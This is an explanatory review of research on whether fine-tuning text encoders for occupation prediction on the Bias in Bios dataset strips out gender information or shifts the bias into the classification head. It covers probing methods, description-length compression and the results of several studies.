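# Does fine-tuning for classification remove demographic information from encoders, or does the bias end up in the classification head?

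## What does it mean to ask whether bias sits in the encoder or in the head?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a paragraph of text or an X-ray image, to one of a fixed list of classes. Many classifiers have an encoder, which turns the input into a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and a classification head, which turns that vector into a predicted class. The encoder is large and usually already trained on a lot of general data, while the head is small and new. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) puts encoder classifiers first among the model families that suit quick, bounded decisions, such as whether an email is spam or which tool a software agent should call. They can answer in tens of milliseconds, while a large language model typically needs half a second or more.

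Such classifiers sometimes treat groups of people differently. One that predicts occupations from biographies, for example, might recognise male surgeons more reliably than female ones. Asking where the bias sits means asking which part of the classifier causes this difference. The encoder may have picked up gender from its general training data, or the head may have learned a skewed rule from the task's examples. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, reported that training encoders to predict occupations sharply reduced the gender information in them, and suggested that much of the remaining bias may come from the head.

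### The parts, and what training does to them

Much of the research on this question uses BERT, a text encoder from Google, or closely related models such as RoBERTa. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT in two stages.

Pre-training uses unlabelled text, in this case English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total. The procedure picks 15% of the word pieces, hides most of them, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the missing pieces better from the text on both sides. It also trains the model to tell whether one passage follows another. Nobody supplies gender labels, but a model can fill the gap in "the nurse said that ___ was tired" more accurately if its weights reflect which pronouns tend to go with which jobs.

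Fine-tuning attaches a new head to the pre-trained encoder and trains the model on labelled examples of a single task. At each step the model computes class probabilities for a small batch of examples, a loss function measures how far these are from the correct labels, and the procedure shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Devlin and colleagues update all the weights in both the encoder and the head, so the two parts change together and in response to each other. This makes bias hard to locate, because the procedure doesn't specify which part should hold which piece of the final rule.

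An engineer can also freeze the encoder and train only the head. Askari and Golnari (2026) do this with chest X-rays in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, training small heads on frozen image encoders to predict radiological findings. Some heads are linear, meaning a single layer of weights, and others have one hidden layer. Because the encoder is frozen, it holds the same information after training as before.

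"Head" also has an unrelated meaning in this literature. An attention head is a component inside an encoder layer that mixes information between positions in the input. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) is therefore about an encoder, not a classification head.

### One biography, from text to occupation

The standard test case is occupation prediction on *Bias in Bios*, a dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, then kept 28 frequent occupations and removed duplicates. This left 397,340 biographies in English, including 118,400 of professors but only 1,406 of rappers. The median biography is 72 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The first sentence of each biography supplies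 the true occupation, and the classifier receives only the text after it.

Their example is a hypothetical nurse, Nancy Lee. The opening sentence gives her profession, so it becomes the label and disappears from the input. What remains is that she graduated from Lehigh University with honours in 1998, and that Nancy has worked for years in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models with 110 million weights, this text would pass through the following steps:

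1. A tokenizer splits the text into pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 and puts a special classification marker in front.
2. Each piece, and the marker too, becomes a vector of 768 numbers. Twelve layers revise these vectors in turn, and each layer draws in information from the rest of the text.
3. After the last layer, the head takes the marker's vector and ignores the others. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) treats this as the baseline arrangement and studies ways of drawing on more layers and tokens.
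4. The head multiplies that vector by a table of weights with one row of 768 numbers per occupation, which yields 28 scores.
5. A function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The occupation with the highest probability is the prediction, with luck "nurse".

The vector that a layer produces for an input is a representation of that input. Write h for the representation that reaches the head, and w(nurse) for the head's row of weights for nurses. The choice between nurse and surgeon then depends on

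score(nurse) − score(surgeon) = (w(nurse) − w(surgeon)) · h,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose that swapping "She" for "He" in Nancy's biography moves h in some direction. The swap alters the choice between these two occupations only if the difference between the two rows gives weight to that direction. So for a pronoun to tip the decision, the encoder has to register it and the head has to respond to it. Already at this point "which part is to blame?" looks less like a question with a single answer.

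The head in this example has 28 × 768 = 21,504 weights, about one for every 5,000 in the encoder.

### Gender in the data, and scrubbing

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which decisions should not depend. *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues) gives race, gender and age as examples. In Bias in Bios the protected attribute is gender, which De-Arteaga and colleagues infer from the pronouns in each biography. They acknowledge that a binary variable leaves out people who do not fit it. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) refers only to biographies with "she/her" or "he/him" pronouns, because nobody asked the people described how they identify. In what follows, "women" and "men" are shorthand for people whose biographies use these pronouns.

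To remove the obvious clues to gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues made a scrubbed version of the data without each person's first name or the words he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs and ms. Nancy Lee's text loses only "She" and "Nancy". A scrubbed biography can still mention a husband or a women's college. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to the curtain at a blind orchestra audition, where the sound of a candidate's shoes may still reveal their gender. Steed and colleagues chose the scrubbed version because it isolates the effect of proxy words such as "husband".

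The scrubbing lists differ between papers. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, name "husband" and "wife" among the terms that scrubbing removes, but neither is on the original list. Other researchers keep the gendered words on purpose. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) feeds the unscrubbed biographies, labeled "hard text" in the paper, to an image generator's text encoder to find gender directions for each profession. A result on Bias in Bios is hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers used.

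### The TPR gap

The usual measure of unequal treatment on this dataset is the TPR gap. TPR stands for true positive rate: among people who really have a given occupation, the share whom the classifier labels correctly. For women and the occupation y, De-Arteaga and colleagues define

Gap(women, y) = TPR(women, y) − TPR(men, y).

In an invented test set of 200 surgeons, 40 are women and 160 are men. If the classifier labels 24 of the women and 128 of the men as surgeons, its TPR is 24/40 = 60% for women and 128/160 = 80% for men, so the gap for women is −20 percentage points. A negative gap means the classifier misses a larger share of women than of men.

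This gap could matter in recruitment. In the example, women are 20% of the surgeons but only 24 of the 152 whom the classifier finds, or just under 16%. A recruiter who worked from the classifier's list would therefore start with a smaller share of women than the profession has. De-Arteaga and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to prove that whenever the rarer gender in an occupation also has the lower TPR, its share of the correctly identified people is smaller than its share of the occupation.

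The TPR gap compares people with the same true occupation, so a classifier that labels more women than men as nurses does not necessarily have a gap, since more of the nurses may be women. The TPR gap does not directly count women whom the classifier wrongly labels as nurses. Researchers measure those errors with a separate gap in false positive rates.

Each of the 28 occupations has its own TPR gap, and papers summarize these gaps differently. Orgad and colleagues either sum the absolute gaps or correlate each occupation's gap with its percentage of women. The sum measures how large the gaps are, while the correlation measures whether they follow the existing gender balance of occupations, even if the gaps are small. Steed and colleagues divide the two rates instead of subtracting them, which in the surgeon example would give 60/80 = 0.75. A method could improve one of these measures without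 changing another.

### Two things that go by the name of bias

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count a layer as biased if gender is markedly easier to extract from its representations than from those of the same architecture with random weights. Whatever the layers contain, De-Arteaga and colleagues measure gender bias only in the classifier's predictions, as the gap in true positive rate (TPR) between women and men. A classifier with no TPR gap could therefore still be biased by the first definition.

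Other authors have proposed names for the two senses of "bias". Orgad and colleagues distinguish "intrinsic bias", in a model's internal representations, from "extrinsic bias", in its performance on a task. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) use "representational fairness" to mean that a protected attribute cannot be recovered from the representations, and "empirical fairness" to mean that the classifier performs equally well for each group. They distinguish representational fairness from intrinsic bias, a term they reserve for pre-trained models before fine-tuning. Plainer terms are "encoded information", for what the representation reveals about a protected attribute, and "output disparity", for a difference between groups in what the classifier predicts or gets right.

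"Bias" can also mean association bias, which is easy to confuse with encoded information. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) uses the term for systematic differences in how a model encodes words that refer to groups, for instance if "woman" lies closer to "nurse" than "man" does. This concerns the vocabulary and is separate from whether the representation of Nancy Lee's biography reveals that its subject is a woman. The paper also criticizes the literature for often treating bias and fairness as near-synonyms, or assuming that one follows from the other.

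Saying that a representation encodes group membership is a weaker claim than it seems. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) use "encode" whenever group membership can be predicted from a representation better than by chance. They add that this need not mean that the model represents group identity explicitly or uses it as a shortcut. Whether group membership is predictable also depends on the data. If most nurses in a dataset are women, a representation that captured only occupation would still allow a reasonable guess at gender.

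A model can encode demographic information without showing disparity in its outputs, and the reverse is also possible. For example, one method that Shen and colleagues compare takes demographic information as an explicit input to make fairer predictions, so its designers want the attribute in the representation. Disparity can occur without encoded information because the representations of women and men can look alike across all occupations together yet differ within a single occupation, which is where the TPR gap is measured.

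The suggestion that bias leaves the encoder and stays in the head uses "bias" in two senses. In the encoder, it means encoded demographic information. A head is a table of weights and holds no representation of any particular person, so its bias has to mean a tendency to produce unequal outputs. The suggestion could well be correct, but a drop in encoded information is not by itself evidence about where the unequal outputs come from.

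### The rival answers

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar propose that fine-tuning suppresses gender information. The loss depends only on how well the model predicts occupations, so training may preserve the features that distinguish nurses from surgeons and weaken others. But if gender is correlated with occupation in the data, the same loss could cause training to preserve gender information too.

Their companion proposal about the head could mean that bias moves there, with the head taking over a role that the encoder's gender information used to play, or that bias arises there. A new head has had no pre-training, so any bias in its weights has to come from fine-tuning, through the labelled examples and the vectors that the encoder supplies.

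A different view is that the information survives in the encoder and the classifier uses it. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* describes a way to check this in CLIP, which encodes images and text in a shared space. The method ranks attention heads by how closely their output aligns with demographic rather than occupational directions, then replaces the output of the top-ranked heads with an average value. If predictions shift in the expected direction, those attention heads carried demographic information that influenced the classification. This test is stricter than showing only that the encoder contains the information.

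Steed and colleagues test what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, which is that stereotypes from pre-training persist through fine-tuning and affect the finished classifier's behaviour. The main alternative is that the fine-tuning data determine the outcome. Women are only 14.6% of the surgeons in the test portion of Bias in Bios, and a model trained on data with that kind of imbalance might end up biased whatever its encoder contained at the start. This would explain the cause of the bias but not its location, because imbalanced data could affect the encoder, the head, or both. Orgad and colleagues hold that bias stems partly from the encoder and partly from the classification layer.

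### Why the answer matters for repair

The proposed remedies differ in how much work they take and how many classifiers they help. If the bias is in the head, an engineer can freeze the encoder and retrain the head's 21,504 weights, perhaps on data with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. If it is in the encoder, the options include retraining 110 million weights or concept erasure, which transforms the representations to try to make a protected attribute unreadable. Repairing the encoder is more work, but it can benefit many classifiers instead of one. If the bias comes from the data, retraining on the same examples may reproduce it.

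The published advice splits along these lines. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar want future work to focus more on the classification components and less on encoder representations alone, Steed and colleagues recommend careful curation of the fine-tuning dataset, and Orgad and colleagues advise practitioners to work on both parts of the model. Orgad and colleagues also warn that if only the head is repaired, the classifier may pass its fairness test while the encoder still holds the gender information, and anyone who later reuses that encoder for another task could reintroduce the bias without knowing it was there.

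Some engineers have fewer options than this suggests, because balancing a dataset by gender and the usual forms of concept erasure both require knowing the gender of the people in the data. Romanov and colleagues point out that protected attributes may be unavailable or illegal to use.

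## How is demographic information in a layer measured, and what can the measurement miss?

Gender information isn't visible in an encoder's weights, so researchers train a probe, a second and much smaller classifier, to predict gender from the representations that a layer produces. The drop in gender information that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar reported is a drop in a probe's score, so what it means depends on what the score measures.

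### Building a probe

For Bias in Bios, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Freeze the encoder, so that nothing done later can change its weights.
2. Run each biography through it and save the vector from the layer of interest, together with the person's gender. In BERT-base that is 768 numbers per biography.
3. Train the probe on some of these pairs. A linear probe for two genders has one list of 768 weights, v, and a constant, b. It computes v · h + b and squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the biography is about a woman.
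4. Test the probe on biographies that it did not see in training.

If half of the test biographies are about women, an accuracy of 50% means that the probe does no better than chance, and 100% means that it always predicts gender correctly from the vector. Researchers repeat this for each layer, and usually for an untrained baseline too (the same architecture with random weights). The baseline matters because "she" and "he" enter even an untrained model as different vectors, and some of that difference remains after twelve layers of random weights.

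### Why accuracy alone misleads

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may succeed by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with part-of-speech tagging, where a probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned every distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. These tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can only get them right by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

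On ELMo, a text encoder from shortly before BERT, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the second also learned most of the random tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units cut the random-tag score to 80.6% and barely changed the real-tag score, which was 97.2%. Training on fewer sentences also widened the gap between the two scores, because real tags follow rules that a probe can learn from a small sample. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, mostly did not help.

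Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. A probe on ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than one on its second, but the probe on the second layer was 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy may have been higher because a probe can identify individual words more easily there.

Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the way to check whether high accuracy comes from the representation or the probe. However, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are poor imitations of language tasks because the ideal solver of a control task is a pure memorizer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe appeared to be the least selective of the probes compared because it scored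 74.48% on random tags, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

A control for a gender probe has to target whatever shortcut the probe might exploit. Giving each biography its own random label wouldn't work, because biographies, unlike words, don't recur between training and test texts. Every probe would score about 50% on the test set, however much it had memorized. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a targeted control for two language models. The shortcut there was a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so the control labels depended on position.

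In Bias in Bios, a gender probe can score well by detecting occupation, which is correlated with gender. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this problem in a controlled setting, where probes scored above 50% on a concept that was absent from the representation, and their accuracy rose with the correlation between that concept and a feature that was present. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also reports that accurate linear probes often rely heavily on spurious correlations. Orgad and colleagues avoid the occupation problem by probing on a test set with equal numbers of women and men in each profession. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar describe no such balancing, so some of what they measure as gender may be occupation. If anything, this makes the drop they report more striking, since fine-tuning on occupations should make occupation easier to detect.

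### Counting bits instead of errors

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure that reflects both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. If a sender has the biographies' vectors and their gender labels, and a receiver has only the vectors, the measure is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to know all the labels.

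Sending one of two equally likely labels without using the vectors takes one bit. This is the uniform code, which takes n log₂ K bits for n labels with K possible values. If the sender and receiver have the same probe, the code can be shorter. Each label then takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the true label. That is 0.15 bits at p = 0.9 but 6.6 bits at p = 0.01, so confident mistakes add many bits.

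The receiver doesn't start out with a trained probe, however. In the online code the two parties build one as they go. The sender transmits a first small block of labels with the uniform code. Both parties train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until no labels remain:

L(online) = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(true labels of the next block, given its vectors and the probe trained so far),

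where t₁ is the size of the first block and the sum runs over the later blocks. Here is an invented case with 16 biographies, in which the probe happens to be equally sure of every label within a block:

| Biographies sent | Probe trained on | Probability of the true gender | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | nothing | 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 2 biographies | 0.6 | 0.74 | 1.47 |
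| 5–8 | 4 biographies | 0.8 | 0.32 | 1.29 |
| 9–16 | 8 biographies | 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.22 |

The total is 5.98 bits, compared with 16 for the uniform code. Compression is the uniform length divided by the online length, here 16 / 5.98 = 2.7. A second encoder might have a gender signal that is harder to find, so that the probabilities in the last three rows are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The final probe is just as good, but it needed more examples to get there, so the total rises to 8.16 bits and compression falls to 2.0.

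Voita and Titov reran the tagging experiment with this measure. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a large probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Code length gave the right order, with 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy gave the wrong result for that layer in eight and code length in none. A second coding method, in which the sender also transmits the probe's weights, gave similar results.

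The measure still depends on how much data the probe gets. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that both accuracy and description length can reverse their ranking of two representations as the dataset grows. In one example, the first representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the second is raw data that determines the label by an exact but obscure rule. The noisy copy ranks higher until there are enough examples for the probe to learn the rule. They propose fixing a target error and measuring how hard it is to reach.

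Whitney and colleagues also explain why researchers don't measure the total information in a layer. The data processing inequality states that no transformation of an input can add information about the label, so the raw text always contains at least as much of this information as any layer. When a later layer scores higher on gender than an earlier one, gender has therefore become easier to extract, even though the later layer contains no more information about it. Similarly, a lower score after fine-tuning shows that the information is harder to extract, but it may still be there.

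### A formula printed upside down

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar use this method, but the formula in their paper defines compression as the online length divided by the uniform length, the inverse of the ratio above. Their numbers can't come from this formula. They report 23.47 for the last layer of BERT-base, which under the formula would mean using more than 23 bits to send a label that takes one bit without a probe. The numbers fit the usual ratio, uniform over online, which Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) state explicitly in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. That ratio also fits the paper's treatment of higher values as more gender information, whereas the printed formula would reverse that interpretation.

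### What a compression of 10 means

For a balanced binary attribute, dividing 1 by the compression gives the average number of bits per label. Orgad and colleagues measured 10.12 for RoBERTa before fine-tuning and 4.12 after it, or about 0.10 and 0.24 bits per label. To turn bits into accuracy, suppose that the probe is equally confident about every biography and also calibrated, meaning that it is right 96% of the time when it gives a probability of 96%. With accuracy a, the average cost per label is then

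H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a).

| Accuracy | Bits per label | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 12.4 |
| 99.5% | 0.05 | 22.0 |

On this scale, a compression of 10.12 corresponds to an accuracy of about 99%, and 4.12 to about 96%. Compression has fallen by more than half, but gender is still almost fully readable. Compression rises steeply at high accuracy, so going from 99% to 99.5% adds more to it than going from 50% to 95%.

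*Shielded Representations* (2023) reports measured values of both accuracy and compression for a probe that recovered gender from BERT's representations of Bias in Bios. Accuracy was 98.49% and compression was 13.58. After one method of concept erasure, compression fell by more than half, to 6.01, while accuracy fell only to 97.08%.

The conversion makes several assumptions, and some of them matter a good deal:

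- **Equal confidence.** A calibrated probe could instead be certain about most biographies and toss a coin for the rest. At 0.24 bits per label it would be guessing on 24% of them and getting half of those wrong, for an accuracy of 88%. So 4.12 is compatible with anything from 88% to 96%, and 10.12 with 95% to 99%.
- **Calibration.** Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, report 1.74 bits per gender label for a fine-tuned BERT, which is worse than the uniform code, although the probe's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 62.3 against 50 for guessing. The likely reason is overconfidence. Compression below 1 does not prove that gender is unreadable.
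- **A steady probe.** The online code averages over early probes with little training data and later ones with plenty. The final probe may be more accurate than the average suggests.
- **The first block.** Orgad and colleagues send the first 2% of labels with the uniform code, which caps compression at 50. Voita and Titov send 0.1%, for a cap of 1,000. High values from different schedules are not strictly comparable.

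A mismatch of units may also have inflated the compression values. In Mendelson and Belinkov's results for balanced binary labels, untrained baselines have a compression of 1.4 at accuracies between 56% and 65%, but probes that weak should score barely above 1. Compression would be too high by a factor of 1.44 if the uniform length were in bits and the online length in natural-logarithm units, the default in most machine-learning software. This is only a guess from the published numbers, but Orgad and colleagues used the same implementation. If their values carry the same factor, 10.12 becomes 7.0 and 4.12 becomes 2.9, which correspond to accuracies of about 98% and 93% for a probe that is equally confident in every prediction. If its confidence varies, the 93% could be as low as 82%. Gender would then be harder to read after fine-tuning than the uncorrected figures imply, but a probe could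 still identify it in most cases.

### Choices that change the answer

Orgad and colleagues, like Mendelson and Belinkov, use linear probes. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a small neural network, as does *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), which tests whether encoders reveal the gender and age of a text's author. The two kinds of probe can give very different results. Suppose two of the numbers in h are always +1 or −1, with the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe can only add these numbers up with fixed weights, so it gets at most three of the four combinations right, an accuracy of 75%. A probe with one hidden layer can get all four right. A low linear score therefore doesn't show that the layer holds no gender information. The linear probe is arguably more relevant for a classifier with a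 linear head, because the head is also limited to a weighted sum. A non-linear probe gives a better idea of what someone could recover if they tried.

A probe's result also depends on which vector it is given. Orgad and colleagues probe the vector of the special marker at the start of the text, which is the one their classification head receives. Lauscher and colleagues average the vectors of all the ordinary tokens and leave out the special ones. An average can reveal gender through the vector for "she" even if little gender information has reached the marker. The marker enters BERT as the same vector for every biography, so a probe on it can't detect gender until the layers have mixed in the rest of the text. A low score in an early layer could therefore mean only that the information is still in the other tokens' vectors. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar don't specify which vector they used, which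 makes their layer-by-layer curves harder to interpret.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of labels. Men wrote 79% of the Reddit posts in one of the datasets that Lauscher and colleagues use, so a probe that always predicts "man" is 79% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on women and the accuracy on men, is only 50%. Lauscher and colleagues report F1 instead of accuracy. Compression has the same weakness when it is measured against a uniform code. Using only the 79/21 split to encode the labels gives a compression of about 1.35. Voita and Titov mention an alternative baseline that accounts for label frequencies. Mendelson and Belinkov balance the labels before probing.

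### What could be read and what the head uses

A probe is trained to predict gender, and its weights are separate from those of the classification head, which is trained to predict occupations. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) calls this disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation.

In the earlier formula for the choice between nurse and surgeon, gender affects the result only if the head's two rows differ along the direction that carries gender. If they don't, gender has no effect on this choice, even though compression could be near its maximum.

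Mendelson and Belinkov found something similar when they studied a shortcut in language understanding rather than a demographic attribute. Their models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tended to answer yes whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. After ordinary fine-tuning, compression for this word overlap was 3.2, and the model got 38.9% of the examples right where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. One training method designed to discourage the shortcut raised that accuracy to 75.3%, but it also raised compression to 4.8. A probe could therefore detect word overlap more easily even though the model relied on it less.

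Interventions on representations have given mixed results about whether models use the features that probes find. In one experiment Belinkov describes, researchers altered a language model's representations with the help of a probe and concluded that probes can find features the model uses. In another, researchers removed properties such as parts of speech and concluded that probes don't always find such features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about what a network relies on, and testing those hypotheses by intervention. For occupation classifiers, that means changing the encoder's representations or the head and checking whether the predictions for women and men change.

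## What happens to gender information when an encoder learns to predict occupations?

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar probed every layer of several encoders to measure the compression of gender before and after fine-tuning on Bias in Bios. They name three encoders in the text (BERT-base, the 24-layer BERT-large and RoBERTa-base), and their plots also include JINA Embeddings, which is popular in document retrieval. They trained the encoders on the 28 occupations for five epochs (passes through the training data) at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ (the learning rate scales each update to the weights). They also compared each fine-tuned encoder with a copy that skipped pre-training and learned the task from random weights.

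### The layers before fine-tuning

In the pre-trained encoders, compression is high from the first layer of BERT-large but low in the early layers of BERT-base. According to Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, compression in every encoder then falls until a layer near the end, where it is clearly lower than in the untrained baseline, and rises steeply after that. It is highest in the last layer, at 23.47 in BERT-base and 23.08 in BERT-large. RoBERTa-base has lower compression throughout.

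They interpret this as a two-phase process in which the early layers abstract away from attributes such as gender and the later layers bring gender back, perhaps because it is useful for other tasks. Simpler explanations are possible. During pre-training, the model has to fill in hidden words from the last layer's vectors, and in a biography many of those words are "he", "she", "his" or "her", so gender should be easy to read from those vectors. The dip in the middle may appear only because they probed the marker's vector while the gender information was still in the other tokens.

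They also conclude that larger models tend to store more gender information. The last layer doesn't support this, since BERT-base has a slightly higher value there than BERT-large. The difference between the two is in the early layers.

A compression of 23.47 corresponds to a probe accuracy of about 99.5%, if the probe is equally confident about every biography. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) measured a similar accuracy of 99.6% for a non-linear probe predicting gender from the last layer of a frozen BERT-base. It also reports 98.9% for FastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, with each biography represented as the sum of its word vectors. Almost all of the gender information in an ordinary biography is therefore available from individual words, especially pronouns. The high values before fine-tuning mainly show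 that a pre-trained encoder preserves information about those words, not how strongly it associates occupations such as nurse or surgeon with a gender.

### The drop, and the inference about the head

After fine-tuning, compression was much lower in all of the encoders. It dropped most in the final layers, where it had been highest, and the last layer supplies the classification head's input. In many cases, compression in the fine-tuned encoder fell below that of the copy that had never been pre-trained. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar plot these results as curves and give no figures for the fine-tuned layers, so the size of the drop can only be estimated by eye.

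A plot of compression can make a small change in probe accuracy look large, because compression rises so steeply at high accuracy. For example, the most effective method Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested for reducing gender information was to retrain BERT-large on text with the gendered terms replaced. That cut compression in the last layer by about half, from 23.08 to 11.98, but on the equal-confidence conversion the probe's accuracy only falls from about 99.5% to about 99%.

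Zakizadeh and Pilehvar infer from the drop after fine-tuning that a large part of the bias in fine-tuned models "may originate from the classification head". In their conclusion, they warn that fine-tuning risks concentrating the remaining bias in the classifier on top. They also use this idea to explain the earlier finding that removing bias from pre-trained encoders does little to reduce output disparities in classifiers built on them.

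Zakizadeh and Pilehvar reason by elimination that, because gender has become hard to read in the encoder and biased predictions are a known problem on this task, the bias is probably in the classification head. The section that contains this inference reports no experiment on the head, such as retraining it, swapping it or examining its weights. It also gives no TPR gap for the fine-tuned classifiers, so the size of the output disparity is unknown. The inference holds only if the gender information left in the encoder is too weak to produce that disparity. Establishing this requires knowing how much is left, because a drop from a very high starting point could still leave enough.

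### Four other measurements

Three years earlier, Orgad and colleagues had measured the same kind of drop in RoBERTa-base. They fine-tuned it on occupation prediction for ten epochs, kept the epoch with the best validation accuracy, and repeated this with ten random seeds. Compression fell from 10.12 to a mean of 4.12. A network with random weights had a compression of 5.61, so gender was easier to extract from it than from the fine-tuned model. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.24, which makes a single fine-tuning run an unreliable basis for comparing encoders.

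They also report a probe accuracy of 90.7%, which is in the lower half of the 88% to 96% range estimated earlier from the compression of 4.12. Guessing would give 50% on their balanced test set.

In 2021, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found a much larger drop. After they fine-tuned BERT for two epochs, the gender F1 of their probe, a small neural network, fell from 99.2 to 62.3. Men make up 53.9% of the dataset, so a probe that always guessed "man" would be right more than half the time.

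More recently, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2024), in *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization*, removed explicit gender indicators from biographies, fine-tuned encoders on them for 15 epochs, and then trained two-layer probes to predict gender. The probes' balanced accuracy was 67.3% for BERT-base and 66.2% for RoBERTa-base, where chance is 50%, so some gender information remained. They report no accuracy from before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much gender information was lost during it.

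They also trained versions with adapters, small trainable layers inserted into an encoder whose own weights stay fixed. The results were nearly the same, 67.0% for BERT-base and 67.3% for RoBERTa-base. At least on this kind of text, it seems to matter little whether training can change the whole encoder or only a small addition to it.

The oldest of these experiments, in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019), used a different type of encoder, a recurrent network that processes text word by word, on top of fixed pre-trained word vectors. After training the network to predict occupations, the researchers froze it and trained a linear probe to predict gender from the layer just before the class scores. The probe's accuracy was 86% with ordinary biographies and 68% with scrubbed ones.

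### Why so much is left in one study and so little in another

| Study | Encoder | Gendered words | Epochs | Probe | Gender after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | kept | 10 | linear | 90.7% accuracy |
| Prost and colleagues | recurrent network | kept | not compared | linear | 86% accuracy |
| Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | BERT | apparently kept | 2 | small neural network | 62.3 F1 |
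| Orgad and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | scrubbed | 10 | linear | 68.8% accuracy |
| Prost and colleagues | recurrent network | scrubbed | not compared | linear | 68% accuracy |
| Masoudian and colleagues | BERT-base | removed | 15 | two-layer | 67.3% balanced accuracy |

Most of the spread comes from whether the text kept its gendered words. Without them, the results lie between 66% and 69% (including RoBERTa-base at 66.2%), although the encoders, the probes and the length of training all differ. Two of the three results with gendered words are far higher. The third, from 2021, has the lowest final score in the table, even though its text presumably kept the pronouns, since its F1 of 99.2 before fine-tuning would be hard to reach on scrubbed text.

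To find out why their probe still reached 68.8% on scrubbed text, Orgad and colleagues trained a simple model to predict gender from the remaining words, deleted the ten most informative words for each gender, and repeated the process. Words that predicted women included "husband" and "children", while those that predicted men included "computer" and "software". "Husband" is on the list of words that their scrubbing was supposed to remove, so some instances evidently survived. Many of these words reflect which jobs women and men hold, but differences persisted within a single job. Among nurses, "midwife" predicted a woman and "emergency" a man.

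The numbers of women and men in each of the 28 occupations, reported by Prost and colleagues, show how much a gender probe can gain by detecting occupation. Someone who knew only a person's occupation, and always guessed the more common gender in it, would be right 62.7% of the time. The same strategy has a balanced accuracy of about 60%, or 61% with the best cut-off. The column headings in the paper look swapped, since they put 17,263 nurses under "male" and 1,738 under "female", but that doesn't affect the calculation.

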